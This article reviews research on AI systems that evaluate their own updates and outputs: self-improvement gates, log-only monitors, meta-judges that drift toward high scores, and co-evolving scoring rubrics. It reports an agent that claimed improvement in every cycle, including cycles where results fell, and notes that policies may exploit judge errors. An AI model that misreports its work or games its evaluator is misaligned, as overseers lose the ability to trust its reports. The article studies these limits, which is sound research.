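The gate correctly accepts every version by its own standard, and after three updates the program has lost half its ability. No candidate was designed to deceive the gate or even contained a copy of it. Moser and colleagues advise occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example if the new limit were long enough for the slow answers. They leave open how much ability a program could lose if whatever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

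Some gates fall outside the impossibility theorem because they guarantee less. A gate can avoid every bad update by rejecting everything, or catch every good one by accepting everything. The Gödel machine is a more useful example of a gate that avoids bad updates, since it accepts only rewrites that come with a proof. If its proof system is sound, it makes no false acceptances, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements under their simple score. A computer can list everything that a fixed proof system proves, but it can't list all the true improvements, because it would have to recognise every program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever.

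The theorem also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because it covers only programs. Moser and colleagues call this a design lesson, but the theorem is no evidence that people judge updates well. If a candidate could reliably predict the person's verdict, it could defeat that person the same way *q* defeats a program.

Their recommendations go further than their proofs in another way. They list timeouts, limits on the number of candidates, restricted programming languages, sandboxing (running a program where it can't affect anything else) and occasional human checks, and call these "the conditions under which correctness guarantees become attainable". Sandboxing may be an excellent precaution, but the theorem about bounded gates uses only the timeouts and the limit on the number of candidates.

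### When the record can't show whether the goal has changed

The gate theorem depends on candidates that can run for any length of time. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a limit that applies even to a monitor with unlimited computing power, if the monitor sees only the system's own record. They use "anchor" to mean the point at which outside information or human judgement enters a system, a slightly broader meaning than the outside standard or evidence itself.

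Suppose a coding agent is supposed to update service *a*. It reaches the service through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. In one run the alias leads to *a*, and in another it leads to *b*. The agent receives the same responses in both runs, so its logs are identical. A monitor that reads only the logs must give the same verdict both times, and one verdict will be wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same logs won't help, but authenticating the service's identity would, because the logs would then differ.

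The proof is clearly valid. Roxanne's notebook about her fuel gauge had the same weakness. The hard part in practice is establishing the premise that two such runs are possible, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to do this for each system. The premise is false when a checkers program records every move and the question is who won, because the moves and the rules determine the winner.

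It's also debatable whether the example shows a change of goal. The agent's code and stated aim are the same in both runs, and only the destination of the alias differs. Li and colleagues count this as goal drift because they define an agent's goal partly by what its internal labels refer to in the world. Someone else might say that the agent still has the right goal but is mistaken about where the alias leads. Either way, the logs can't reveal the error. But most people would take "goal drift" to mean a change in what the agent is trying to do, and the example doesn't show that a record must fail to reveal such a change.

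A separate theorem shows that no algorithm can predict, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever. For any program, one can build a system that simulates it step by step and switches to another goal if the program ever stops. Predicting whether this system will keep its goal forever then requires knowing whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. As with the gate theorem, the difficulty goes away for any fixed period, because one can run the simulation to the end of that period.

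Li and colleagues also calculate how often to check a system. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then *L* units in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. The designer chooses a minimum target for this probability, which limits how many units the system can complete between checks. With *p* = 0.95, a target of 0.5 allows 13 units, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. A target of 0.9 allows only 2 units.

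The model doesn't show that frequent checks are worth having. Suppose a job has 100 units, and each check catches and corrects an existing error 99 per cent of the time. With checks at most 13 units apart, the probability that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error behind is at most 3.8 per cent. With a single check at the end, the probability that it leaves an error behind is at most 1.0 per cent. Li and colleagues warn that these figures don't show which schedule is better, because the first includes errors that a later check may repair. Their case for checking along the way rests more on the risk of actions that can't be undone, and they list whether intermediate checks are worth the resources they use as an open question.

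The paper's largest claim is that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. The proposition about records shows that some verdicts need outside information, but this could come from a sensor, a database or an authenticated address, so the proposition doesn't imply the larger claim. Human authority enters through the definitions, under which a person or institution sets the goal and only they may revise it. There are good moral and legal reasons for this restriction, and Li and colleagues themselves treat who may revise the goal as a normative question.

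They also draw a parallel with Turing's 1939 work on extending systems of logic. Adding to a system the statement that it is consistent gives a stronger system, and the step can then be repeated. Adding the statement is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always determine which ways of continuing the series are valid. Turing called the ability to recognise the valid ones "intuition". The comparison is suggestive, but it would support a special role for people only if people have this ability, which would need a separate argument, according to the paper's supplement. The evidence on human checking is mixed. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone.

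## A language model that judges its own judgments

A gate that relies on a learned evaluator needs a way to check that evaluator. If the evaluator is a language model, the simplest check is to use the same model with different instructions. An engineer can ask it to grade its own answers and then to grade those grades. This method lacks the certainty that a Gödel machine gets from its proofs, but it works for tasks that nobody has axioms for, such as wording a tactful letter.

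Yuan and colleagues introduced a method called self-rewarding in 2024. A model writes several answers to a question and scores them, and training makes it more likely to write answers like those it scored highly. This trains the model to answer, but not directly to judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was why the model soon stopped improving. If it remains a mediocre judge, training may stall, or it may learn to write answers that score well because of its judging mistakes. They therefore gave the model a third role, as a meta-judge that compares its own judgments.

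### One model in three roles

The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta that is tiny by the standards of 2026. Before the loop began, Wu and colleagues briefly trained it as a judge on answers that people had ranked. Each round then used 5,000 prompts and went like this:

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt, or 35,000 in all.
2. It judges each answer 11 times. A judgment is a short explanation followed by a score out of 5, and the answer's final score is the average.
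3. For each prompt, a program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. These pairs are the training data for answering.
4. The program also finds the answer to each prompt whose 11 scores varied most. The model, now acting as meta-judge, reads two of that answer's judgments at a time and picks the better one. It does this for every pair of judgments, in both orders.
5. The program converts the results into a rating for each judgment, then pairs the highest-rated judgment with the lowest. These pairs are the training data for judging.
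6. Training on both sets of pairs makes the model more likely to write the preferred texts and less likely to write the others. The new model starts the next round.

Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the model compares each pair in both orders, so step 4 can take 110 comparisons per prompt. Both orders are used because language models are often biased toward the text that comes first. The program also corrects for any remaining bias. For example, if the judgment shown first wins 60 of 100 comparisons, a win counts as 0.4 for a judgment shown first and 0.6 for one shown second.

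The ratings in step 5 are Elo scores, which chess players also use. Each judgment *m* gets a number ε*ₘ*, and the program looks for the numbers that best fit the results, assuming that

probability that *m* beats *n* = e^(ε*ₘ* − ε*ₙ*) / (1 + e^(ε*ₘ* − ε*ₙ*)).

A judgment rated 1 point above another should win about 73 per cent of the comparisons between them. The method gives every judgment a rating even if the comparisons are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

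There were four rounds. The first two trained the model both to answer and to judge, and the last two trained only its answering.

### What GPT-4 preferred and what people preferred

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and picks the better one, and the scoring corrects for the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers. The original Llama model won 22.9 per cent of these comparisons.

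| Stage | Win rate without the meta-judge | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| After the initial training as a judge | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Most of the improvement came without a meta-judge. The version with one finished about 4 points ahead, but almost all of that lead appeared in round 4, when neither version was being trained to judge, so it's hard to say exactly what the meta-judge contributed. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult questions, the final scores were 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and 27.3 per cent without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

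GPT-4 is an outside standard in the sense that nothing the Llama model did could change it. But it's also a language model, so it may share some of Llama's preferences. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the Llama model's judgments with human rankings of 580 answers. The original model agreed with the human rankings 62.8 per cent of the time. After rounds one to four, it agreed 57.7, 66.6, 63.4 and 63.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

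After four rounds, GPT-4 favored the model's answers far more than at the start, but the model's own judgments agreed with people's about as well as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judge had adapted to the model's answers, which had become less like the ones people ranked. The results also fit another explanation, that the model lost some skill at judging during rounds 3 and 4, which trained the same weights only to answer.

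### How a preference for high scores fed itself

In round 1, when two judgments gave the same answer different scores, the meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63.0 per cent of the time. That could be harmless, since the higher score may often have been fairer. After one round of training, it picked the higher score 97.7 per cent of the time, so the two scores alone almost always predicted its choice.

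The judge changed too. Wu and colleagues had each version score answers written by the original model. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds, although the model that wrote the answers hadn't changed. This is evaluator drift, and the bias probably grew like this:

1. The program chooses answers whose scores vary a lot, so the meta-judge usually has both high and low scores to choose from.
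2. The meta-judge leans slightly towards high scores.
3. The winning judgments therefore tend to contain higher scores than the losing ones.
4. Training makes the judge more likely to write judgments like the winners, and a high score is the easiest feature to copy.
5. The judge and the meta-judge are the same model, so this training also changes the meta-judge. It now picks the higher score almost every time.
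6. The training pairs in the next round therefore favour high scores almost without exception.

Suppose the program trained on 100 pairs of judgments with different scores. In round 1, 63 would favour the higher score and 37 the lower, a surplus of 26. In round 2, the surplus would be about 95. The real program probably exaggerates the bias more, because it trains on the best and worst of 11 judgments. The measurements don't show why step 5 had such a large effect. Perhaps a model that has learned to write generous judgments also rates them more highly.

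No step checks whether the answer deserved its score. If the judge gave every answer a 5, its judgments would agree perfectly and the meta-judge would have no differing scores to choose between. Samuel's checkers program could likewise have satisfied its learning rule by giving every position the same score.

Generous scoring becomes a problem when it crowds scores together near the maximum. Adding 0.3 to every score would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged, and the training pairs depend mostly on that ranking. But if two answers that once scored 4.2 and 4.8 both score 4.9, as might now happen, the program has nothing to learn from them. The judge partly avoided this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to give whole points.

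Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge became worse at telling answers apart as its scores rose. The meta-judge's bias towards whichever judgment came first also grew despite the correction, rising by their measure from 47.8 to 87.8 per cent for judgments with equal scores. They say this bias held back progress in round 3. The meta-judge didn't detect either bias, and people found both by counting its choices.

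### Standards that stayed outside the loop

The paper's abstract says the results suggest a potential for "self-improving models without human supervision". The paper mentions one exception, the human-ranked answers used at the start, but people also set several other standards that the model couldn't change.

The judge's prompt is the most obvious thing that stayed the same throughout. Under its rubric, an answer earns one point for relevance, another for addressing much of the question, and so on, up to a fifth for an expert answer without padding. The fourth point requires the answer to be clearly written from the perspective of an AI assistant. The meta-judge is given the same rubric and picks the judgment that follows it better. It could therefore mark down a judgment for misapplying the fourth criterion, but it could not reject the criterion itself. Some later systems train the rubric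 as well.

A second standard was a rule about length. Judges tend to favour long answers, so with self-rewarding alone the answers get longer every round. Wu and colleagues had the program treat close scores as equal. Suppose the best of seven answers scores 4.8, the worst scores 3.8, and the rule's setting is 0.4. The program then treats every answer scoring at least 4.4 as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner, even if another scored higher. It treats every answer scoring 4.2 or less as equally bad and picks the longest as the loser.

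Researchers overruled the judge's bias towards long answers with a rule whose strength they set to 0 in the first round, 0.32 in the next two and 0.4 in the last. In the last round, answers averaged 2,003 characters with the rule and 2,212 without it. The researchers added the rule because they had noticed the bias, and a bias that nobody had noticed would have gone into the training data uncorrected.

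The human rankings in the starting data also shaped the judge's initial standard for a good answer, and a larger model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, had written the prompts by following eight examples. People could read part of the goal in the rubric and the length rule, but the rest was encoded in the weights of a model already trained on other people's choices.

### Later meta-judges

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys what followed and calls research on the subject still sparse. Its definition of a meta-judge also covers models that evaluate people's judgments. In one later system, by Yuran Li and colleagues, several models score each judgment, and a program discards any that score below a threshold. On a benchmark with known answers, this improved precision by about 8 per cent over a single meta-judge, but the test used only 350 judgments.

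Trivedi and colleagues had a model write several judgments of the same text and then learn from pairs of them. One way they chose the better judgment was to check it against a known correct score. This provides the evidence that Wu's loop lacks, but it works only where someone already has the correct score. Chiyu Ma and colleagues instead gave a meta-judge the verdicts of several different models. Larger groups made the meta-judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, but adding a supposedly unbiased member had little effect unless the meta-judge could recognise which one it was.

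Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking language models on top of one another has limited value, because the models share similar biases and meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth". Wu's results fit this conclusion quite well, although comparing two conflicting scores for the same answer may at least show which is wrong.

### Fixed judges and moving judges

If a judge drifts when it shares its weights with the model it trains, an engineer could freeze a copy at the start of training and use that as the judge. Stranges and Yang (2026) compared the two arrangements in *What Is Missing*. Their judge describes what an answer lacks, and a separate program converts the answer and the description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The answer scores higher when the two lists are more similar. If the judge finds nothing missing, the answer gets the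 maximum score of 1.

They used the same Llama model as Wu and colleagues. One version learned from a frozen copy of itself and another from its own current state. They compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer.

| How training scored the answers | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| At random | 49.9% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 50.1% |
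| What is missing, moving judge | 51.3% |
| What is missing, fixed judge | 52.0% |

The model with the fixed judge came out ahead by seven answers in 1,000, or 0.7 points. With that many prompts, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 1.6 points, and Stranges and Yang say that none of the differences was statistically significant. The model with the fixed judge also improved more on the training program's own measure of error. But that measure shows how well the model had learned the judge's preferences, not how good those preferences were, so one would expect more improvement with a judge whose preferences don't change.

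Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a judge that changes during training gives the model an unstable target. Wu and colleagues' results make this plausible, since their meta-judge became badly biased after a single round. But a frozen judge can't improve, so if the model finds answers that the judge overrates, the judge will go on overrating them. Wu and colleagues didn't test a frozen judge, since the judge in their simpler version also changed whenever the model learned to answer. Neither experiment settles which arrangement is better over a long run.

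### Preferring familiar text

A model that judges itself may also favour text because it wrote it. The review in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites two earlier papers as evidence for this. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that language models used as judges tend to prefer answers like their own. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models can recognise their own text, and that the better they are at this, the more they prefer it. In 2026, Silva and colleagues still listed favouritism towards similar models among the problems with judges.

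How much a judge's preference for its own text affects a loop depends on what it compares. In Wu's loop, the same model wrote and judged every answer, so this preference couldn't favour one answer over another unless some seemed more typical of the model than others. The bias would matter more if the loop also included answers by people or other models, because the judge might reject a correction for sounding unfamiliar. The bias probably didn't inflate the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compared Llama's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. This preference would have counted against Llama, unless training had made Llama sound more like GPT-4.

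### When the judge can't see the result

The meta-judge in Wu's loop reads the question, the answer, two judgments and the rubric. It has no evidence that the judge didn't also have. Two studies from 2026 tested how much this matters when a system acts on its judge's verdicts.

Park and Choi had an AI agent edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated sign-ups from four features of the site, which were whether it had a clear button to click, its page size, the number of steps and the text length. The simulator ran on a separate network, and each run began with a test to confirm that the agent couldn't reach it. In each of six cycles, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and rejected ones were undone.

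The experiment compared three evaluators, with three runs each. The first accepted the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject anything unproven. The third accepted a change only if the simulator recorded more sign-ups. With each evaluator, 10 of the 18 proposed changes failed to increase sign-ups.

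| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 |

The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, so all three did well at first. In one run without an outside check, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three cycles by removing steps and adding a clear button. It then added a customer testimonial and other standard marketing features, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, including every cycle of this run.

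The stronger model's mistakes sounded sensible. It accepted a new page header and a list of benefits as a clean, simple change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It could measure the page's size from the files, but it couldn't know how much that size affected sign-ups.

The simulator's perfect record means little, because Park and Choi defined a helpful change as one that increased the simulator's count. Their experiment is also open to the objection that the judge had to fail in the world they built. They partly answer this with a second task, in which success meant meeting five written requirements that the judge could check in the files. With that evidence available, the stronger model could do the job. It accepted no unhelpful changes, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own word were unhelpful.

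Park and Choi go too far when they describe the stronger model's error rate on the first task as effectively the same as the agent's. The stronger model blocked six unhelpful changes that the agent would have accepted, and the site ended with 10 more sign-ups. A stronger judge helped, but it didn't make up for the missing evidence. That evidence didn't need to be detailed, because in a further test the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted each change, and the site still reached an average of 110.0 sign-ups.

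The simulator was also only a proxy for what a business would want. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose by 7. The stronger model rejected this change because it would bring in unverified accounts. That is a good reason, but the rejection appears as a mistake in the table.

### Feedback that makes answers worse

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judge different material to read. In one of their examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replies that its sources don't give a price. When the judge read only the reply, it found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also read the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

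Researchers tested three judges on whether a source document supported given claims. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it caught and the share of supported claims it accepted, so guessing would score 0.5. The worst judge with the document scored higher (0.775) than the best judge without it (0.587). The test covered a single round of judging, and nobody acted on the verdicts.

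In a separate experiment, models revised their answers after reading a judge's feedback. The 1,080 answers had to meet 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as limits on length. Before revision, they met about 84 per cent.

| Feedback | Change in requirements met |
|---|---|
| From a judge that saw only the answer | −14.5 points |
| None, just an instruction to revise | +2.5 points |
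| From a judge that also saw the instructions | +3.8 points |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | +5.9 points |

The judge that saw only the answer was worse than no judge. With its feedback, models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, whereas models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. In a test with 300 of the answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1 per cent to 73.1 after one round, 70.6 after two and 68.3 after three.

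A judge that hasn't seen the instructions is an extreme case, so Kumar and colleagues tried a more realistic one. The judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as might happen if a company kept them in a separate file. Its feedback still lowered the score by 8.0 points. On a question-answering task, a judge that saw the question but not the source also made the results worse, but no more than telling the model to revise without feedback did.

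Kumar and colleagues, who work for the company Hosho, wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set. Their results are therefore better evidence than the theory behind them, which treats a judge as a kind of thermostat. They didn't use their most expensive judge in the revision experiments, so only Park and Choi tested a stronger judge in a loop.

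The judge's quality mattered once it had the evidence. On arithmetic problems, feedback from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the share of correct answers by 2.0 points, even when Gemini could read the problem. Feedback from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the same information, raised the share by 5.7 points. Telling the model to revise without any feedback lowered it the most, by 19.3 points, because the model changed 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones.

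## Scoring criteria that are trained together with the model they score

The rubric in Wu and colleagues' experiment stayed fixed, even as the model applying it shifted towards high scores. People who grade by hand often revise their criteria while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that agree best with those marks. The practitioners needed criteria before they could mark anything, but reading the outputs led them to add new criteria and reinterpret old ones. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

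Criteria drift can be sensible. Suppose a teacher plans to reward clear structure, reads 20 essays and finds that all of them are clearly structured. Her criterion doesn't help her rank them, so she starts to consider whether each essay's evidence supports its conclusion. She corrects her rule and her verdicts against each other, so she is neither a methodist nor a particularist. But she marked the first essays by a different standard from the last ones, so she ought to re-mark them. A study of nine people can't show how common this kind of drift is.

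Several research groups have since trained language models to write new criteria while another model, or the same one in another role, learns to meet them.

### When the answers become too similar

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, starts from the teacher's problem. As a policy improves, its answers to a question become more alike, and broad criteria such as clarity stop distinguishing them. The policy then has little to learn from. Suppose it moves a small amount of probability, ε, from answer *j* to answer *i*. If *Eᵢ* and *Eⱼ* are the two scores, the policy's expected score changes by

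ε × (*Eᵢ* − *Eⱼ*).

With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, moving one percentage point of probability raises the expected score by 0.002. With equal scores, it changes nothing.

In one example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane. An untrained model wrote criteria such as whether an answer included step-by-step reasoning, and both answers scored 15. After training, the model's criteria included whether an answer gave its values for mass and radius and compared its estimate with the options. The better answer then scored 53 and the other 24.

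The system, DynamicRubric, has three parts. The policy writes eight answers to each question. A rubric generator reads the question and all eight answers, writes yes-or-no criteria, and gives each a weight from 1 to 5. A verifier, which is also a language model, checks every answer against every criterion. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. The policy and the generator start as separate copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training alternates between them:

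1. The policy stays fixed while the generator learns. The generator writes rubrics for the policy's current answers, and training rewards rubrics that separate those answers and agree with an outside ranking.
2. The generator stays fixed while the policy learns. The policy writes new answers, the generator writes a rubric for them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The next round starts from the improved policy's answers. The verifier stays frozen throughout, so training can't raise a score by changing how the verifier checks a criterion. But the verifier still makes mistakes, and the policy may learn to exploit them.

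### Why separating answers isn't enough

The reward for separating answers depends on *p*, the share of the eight answers that meet a criterion. Each criterion earns

*p*(1 − *p*),

and the rubric earns the weighted average. A criterion earns 0 if all the answers meet it or none do, and the maximum of 0.25 if half do. The generator therefore can't succeed by giving every answer the same score, as Samuel's checkers program could have. But if every yes became a no, *p* would become 1 − *p*. The reward would stay the same and the ranking would reverse.

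Suppose someone asks how to store cooked rice, and the policy writes four answers. Rubric 1 has two criteria: the answer gives a safe storage time (weight 2) and advises cooling the rice quickly (weight 1). Rubric 2 also has two criteria: the answer avoids a specific storage time (weight 2) and leaves out any advice on cooling (weight 1).

| Answer | Storage time? | Cooling advice? | Score under rubric 1 | Score under rubric 2 |
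|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| D | no | no | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Two of the four answers meet each criterion, so both rubrics receive the maximum of 0.25. A policy trained with rubric 2 would learn to leave out the useful advice.

To supply a direction, the researchers used Nectar, a public collection of questions with seven ranked answers each. The generator doesn't see the ranked answers. It writes a rubric from the policy's own answers, and the verifier then applies that rubric to the ranked ones. If *S* is the score under the rubric, each pair of a better and a worse answer contributes

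log [1 / (1 + e^−(*S*(better) − *S*(worse)))],

with more weight for pairs near the top of the ranking and for close neighbours. Suppose the ranking for the rice question has just two answers, a better one like A and a worse one like D. Rubric 1 earns −0.31 and rubric 2 earns −1.31, so training favours rubric 1.

The ranking is an anchor because neither the policy nor the generator can change it. But GPT-4 produced Nectar's rankings, so the anchor reflects another language model's preferences. The ranked answers also date from 2023, so a rubric could sort them correctly and still misjudge the finer differences between a stronger policy's answers.

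Removing the ranking lowered accuracy only slightly. On six benchmarks of preferences between answers, the full method picked the preferred answer 58.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56.9 per cent without the ranking and 52.7 per cent without the reward for separation. If the ranking were the only source of direction, removing it should have lowered accuracy far more. The generator's instructions probably explain much of this, because they require that a "yes" always mean the answer is good. Qwen3-8B could also distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent before this training began. A longer run without the ranking might have drifted further.

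### Against fixed criteria

For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on fixed rubrics that a much larger Qwen model had written from the questions, without seeing any answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 9.0% |
| Fixed rubrics from the larger model | 58.5% | 15.7% |
| DynamicRubric | 67.1% | 21.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another language model, judged these answers. When GPT-4.1 repeated the scoring, DynamicRubric's lead on AlpacaEval 2 grew to 13 points.

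This comparison changes two things at once, because DynamicRubric's generator both reads the answers and learns during training. Another experiment isolates the effect of updating the generator. After one round, the researchers continued to train the policy with either the existing generator or one updated on the policy's new answers. The updated generator produced better results on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. More training on the original policy's answers could make a generator worse. These results cover two rounds, so they can't show whether the benefit continues.

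An evaluator's accuracy poorly predicted its value in training. Nemotron-70B, a learned evaluator that gives each answer a single score, picked the better answer 85.2 per cent of the time on one benchmark, against 69.8 per cent for DynamicRubric. But a policy trained with Nemotron won only 35.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, fewer than before training. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *EvoLM*, where a different learned evaluator was by far the most accurate in the comparison but produced the weakest policy. This is a common problem with proxies, since a benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones that score well.

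WeChat's search service now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric for its AI answer feature, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a trial against the previous model, the number of searches, the time people spent and their positive responses all rose significantly, though the company withholds the figures. Users are a better outside check than another language model, but a rise in searches is ambiguous evidence of quality, since people may search more because the answers are good or because they leave something out.

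### Known answers, agreement and time

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCER, a method that uses known correct answers to select scoring criteria. One model solves mathematics problems and also writes criteria for the reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A criterion counts only if, across several attempts at a problem, meeting it has a correlation of more than 0.2 with getting the right answer.

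Suppose 4 of 8 attempts are right, and a criterion fits 3 of the right attempts and 1 of the wrong ones. Its correlation with correctness is 0.5, so it counts, while the opposite criterion has a correlation of −0.5 and doesn't count. Correlation is a loose test, because a habit can accompany correct answers without helping to produce them. But the model also earns a separate reward for answering correctly.

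The larger of the two models solved 37.5 per cent of problems from a 2024 American school competition, compared with 34.8 per cent for a version that learned only from final answers. It did better on six of seven benchmarks and worse on a set of medical questions. Final answers were scored against known ones, without a judge. The main experiments have no baseline with a fixed rubric. The closest comparison is with a version that gave the criterion-writing role no reward for useful criteria, and it did worse.

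Sheng and colleagues also trained a model on the rubric scores alone, with no reward for right answers. It still improved, while a model that received random scores didn't. This doesn't show that the criteria would work without known answers, because the method's definition of which criteria count still depends on those answers.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for medical, writing and science questions that may have no single correct answer. The model writes eight answers to a question, then four sets of criteria for scoring them. A frozen copy of the original model removes criteria that contain errors or make unsupported demands, and a larger frozen model scores the answers using the remaining criteria. Each set gets a higher reward if it gives the answers different scores and if its scores correlate with the average from the other sets.

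If one of four sets of criteria ranks the answers backwards, it correlates negatively with the others and earns nothing for agreement. But if three sets are backwards, the one sensible set earns nothing. Agreement therefore favors whichever direction most of the sets already share, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish correctness. The policy also receives a score on a fixed list of base criteria, which limits how much the changing criteria can influence it.

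In EvoLM, Li and colleagues assume that the policy improves during training, so a recent answer should be better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. The rubric generator writes a rubric from the question alone. A small frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, then scores both answers by that rubric, and the generator's reward increases with the recent answer's lead over the older one. The generator and policy are the same Qwen3-8B model with different instructions, and training switches between the two roles every 50 steps.

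| System | Source of direction | Result with changing criteria | Result with fixed criteria | Who did the final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicRubric | Ranked answers | 67.1 | 58.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then GPT-4.1 |
| EvoRubric | Agreement among sets of criteria, plus a frozen checker | 56.3 | 52.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| EvoLM | Newer answers assumed better | 69.3 | 66.7 | Mostly known answers and program tests |

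The rows use different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row. EvoRubric's figures are averages over three training runs of its 8-billion-parameter model. Its lead over fixed criteria is 3.4 points at that size and 2.1 points at 14 billion parameters. EvoRubric also provides the most direct evidence that training the criterion writer helps. When Guan and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for its criteria but kept everything else the same, its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 45.1 to 41.6.

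### How much EvoLM takes from outside

Li and colleagues describe EvoLM as improving itself "without external supervision". This is fair in the sense that nobody labels answers during training and no program checks them against a key, but the system still needs a standard from somewhere.

The direction of training depends on the assumption that newer answers are better, which nothing in the loop tests. Suppose a policy's answers grow from 250 words to 300 over 50 steps without becoming more useful. A criterion such as "covers the subject in detail" will favour the newer answers, so the generator earns a reward for writing it. The policy then earns a reward for meeting that criterion and writes still longer answers, so the criterion favours the newer answers again in the next round. Li and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that their policy didn't develop this problem, but those benchmarks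 are outside the loop.

The judge is also an outside standard that training never changes. The generator can succeed only with criteria that this judge can apply, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how complex the criteria can become.

Most of the standard probably comes from the original Qwen3-8B, which its makers had already trained to give good answers. When that model wrote rubrics without further training, a policy that learned from them averaged 67.5 per cent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 per cent for rubrics by GPT-4.1. The full method added less than 2 points to the 67.5. Training also penalises the generator for moving too far from the original model.

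EvoLM's lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics depends heavily on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark on which EvoLM's policy scored 86.2 per cent and the policy trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics scored 58.7. Without that benchmark, their averages are 67.7 and 67.4. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to ordinary open-ended requests, EvoLM's policy did worse, scoring 42.2 against 45.5. The method is meant for tasks that have no answer key, but its clearest gain was on code, which can be tested automatically.

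A better test of training both roles together is to compare it with training the generator first, freezing it, and then training the policy. The best version of the sequential method averaged 68.3 per cent, one point below EvoLM. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the generator also had to learn from different kinds of pairs. While the policy stayed fixed, there were no older and newer answers to compare.

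One variation in the paper makes the role of the rubrics harder to interpret. It dropped the reward for correct formatting and used a simpler reward for ranking the pairs, and by step 1,000 only 23 per cent of the rubrics were in the required format. The policy still averaged 69.5 per cent, slightly more than with the main version. Either the judge worked well even with badly formed rubrics, or their exact content mattered less than Li and colleagues suggest.

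### Checking the criteria themselves

A policy's benchmark score is only indirect evidence about the criteria it learned from, because a good model can improve despite some bad criteria. Guan and colleagues therefore had three people with experience of medical rubrics read the criteria for 20 questions. With the frozen checker in place, 8 of 157 criteria were invalid, compared with 75 of 192 without it. The invalid criteria included factual errors and requirements about length or style that nothing in the question supported.

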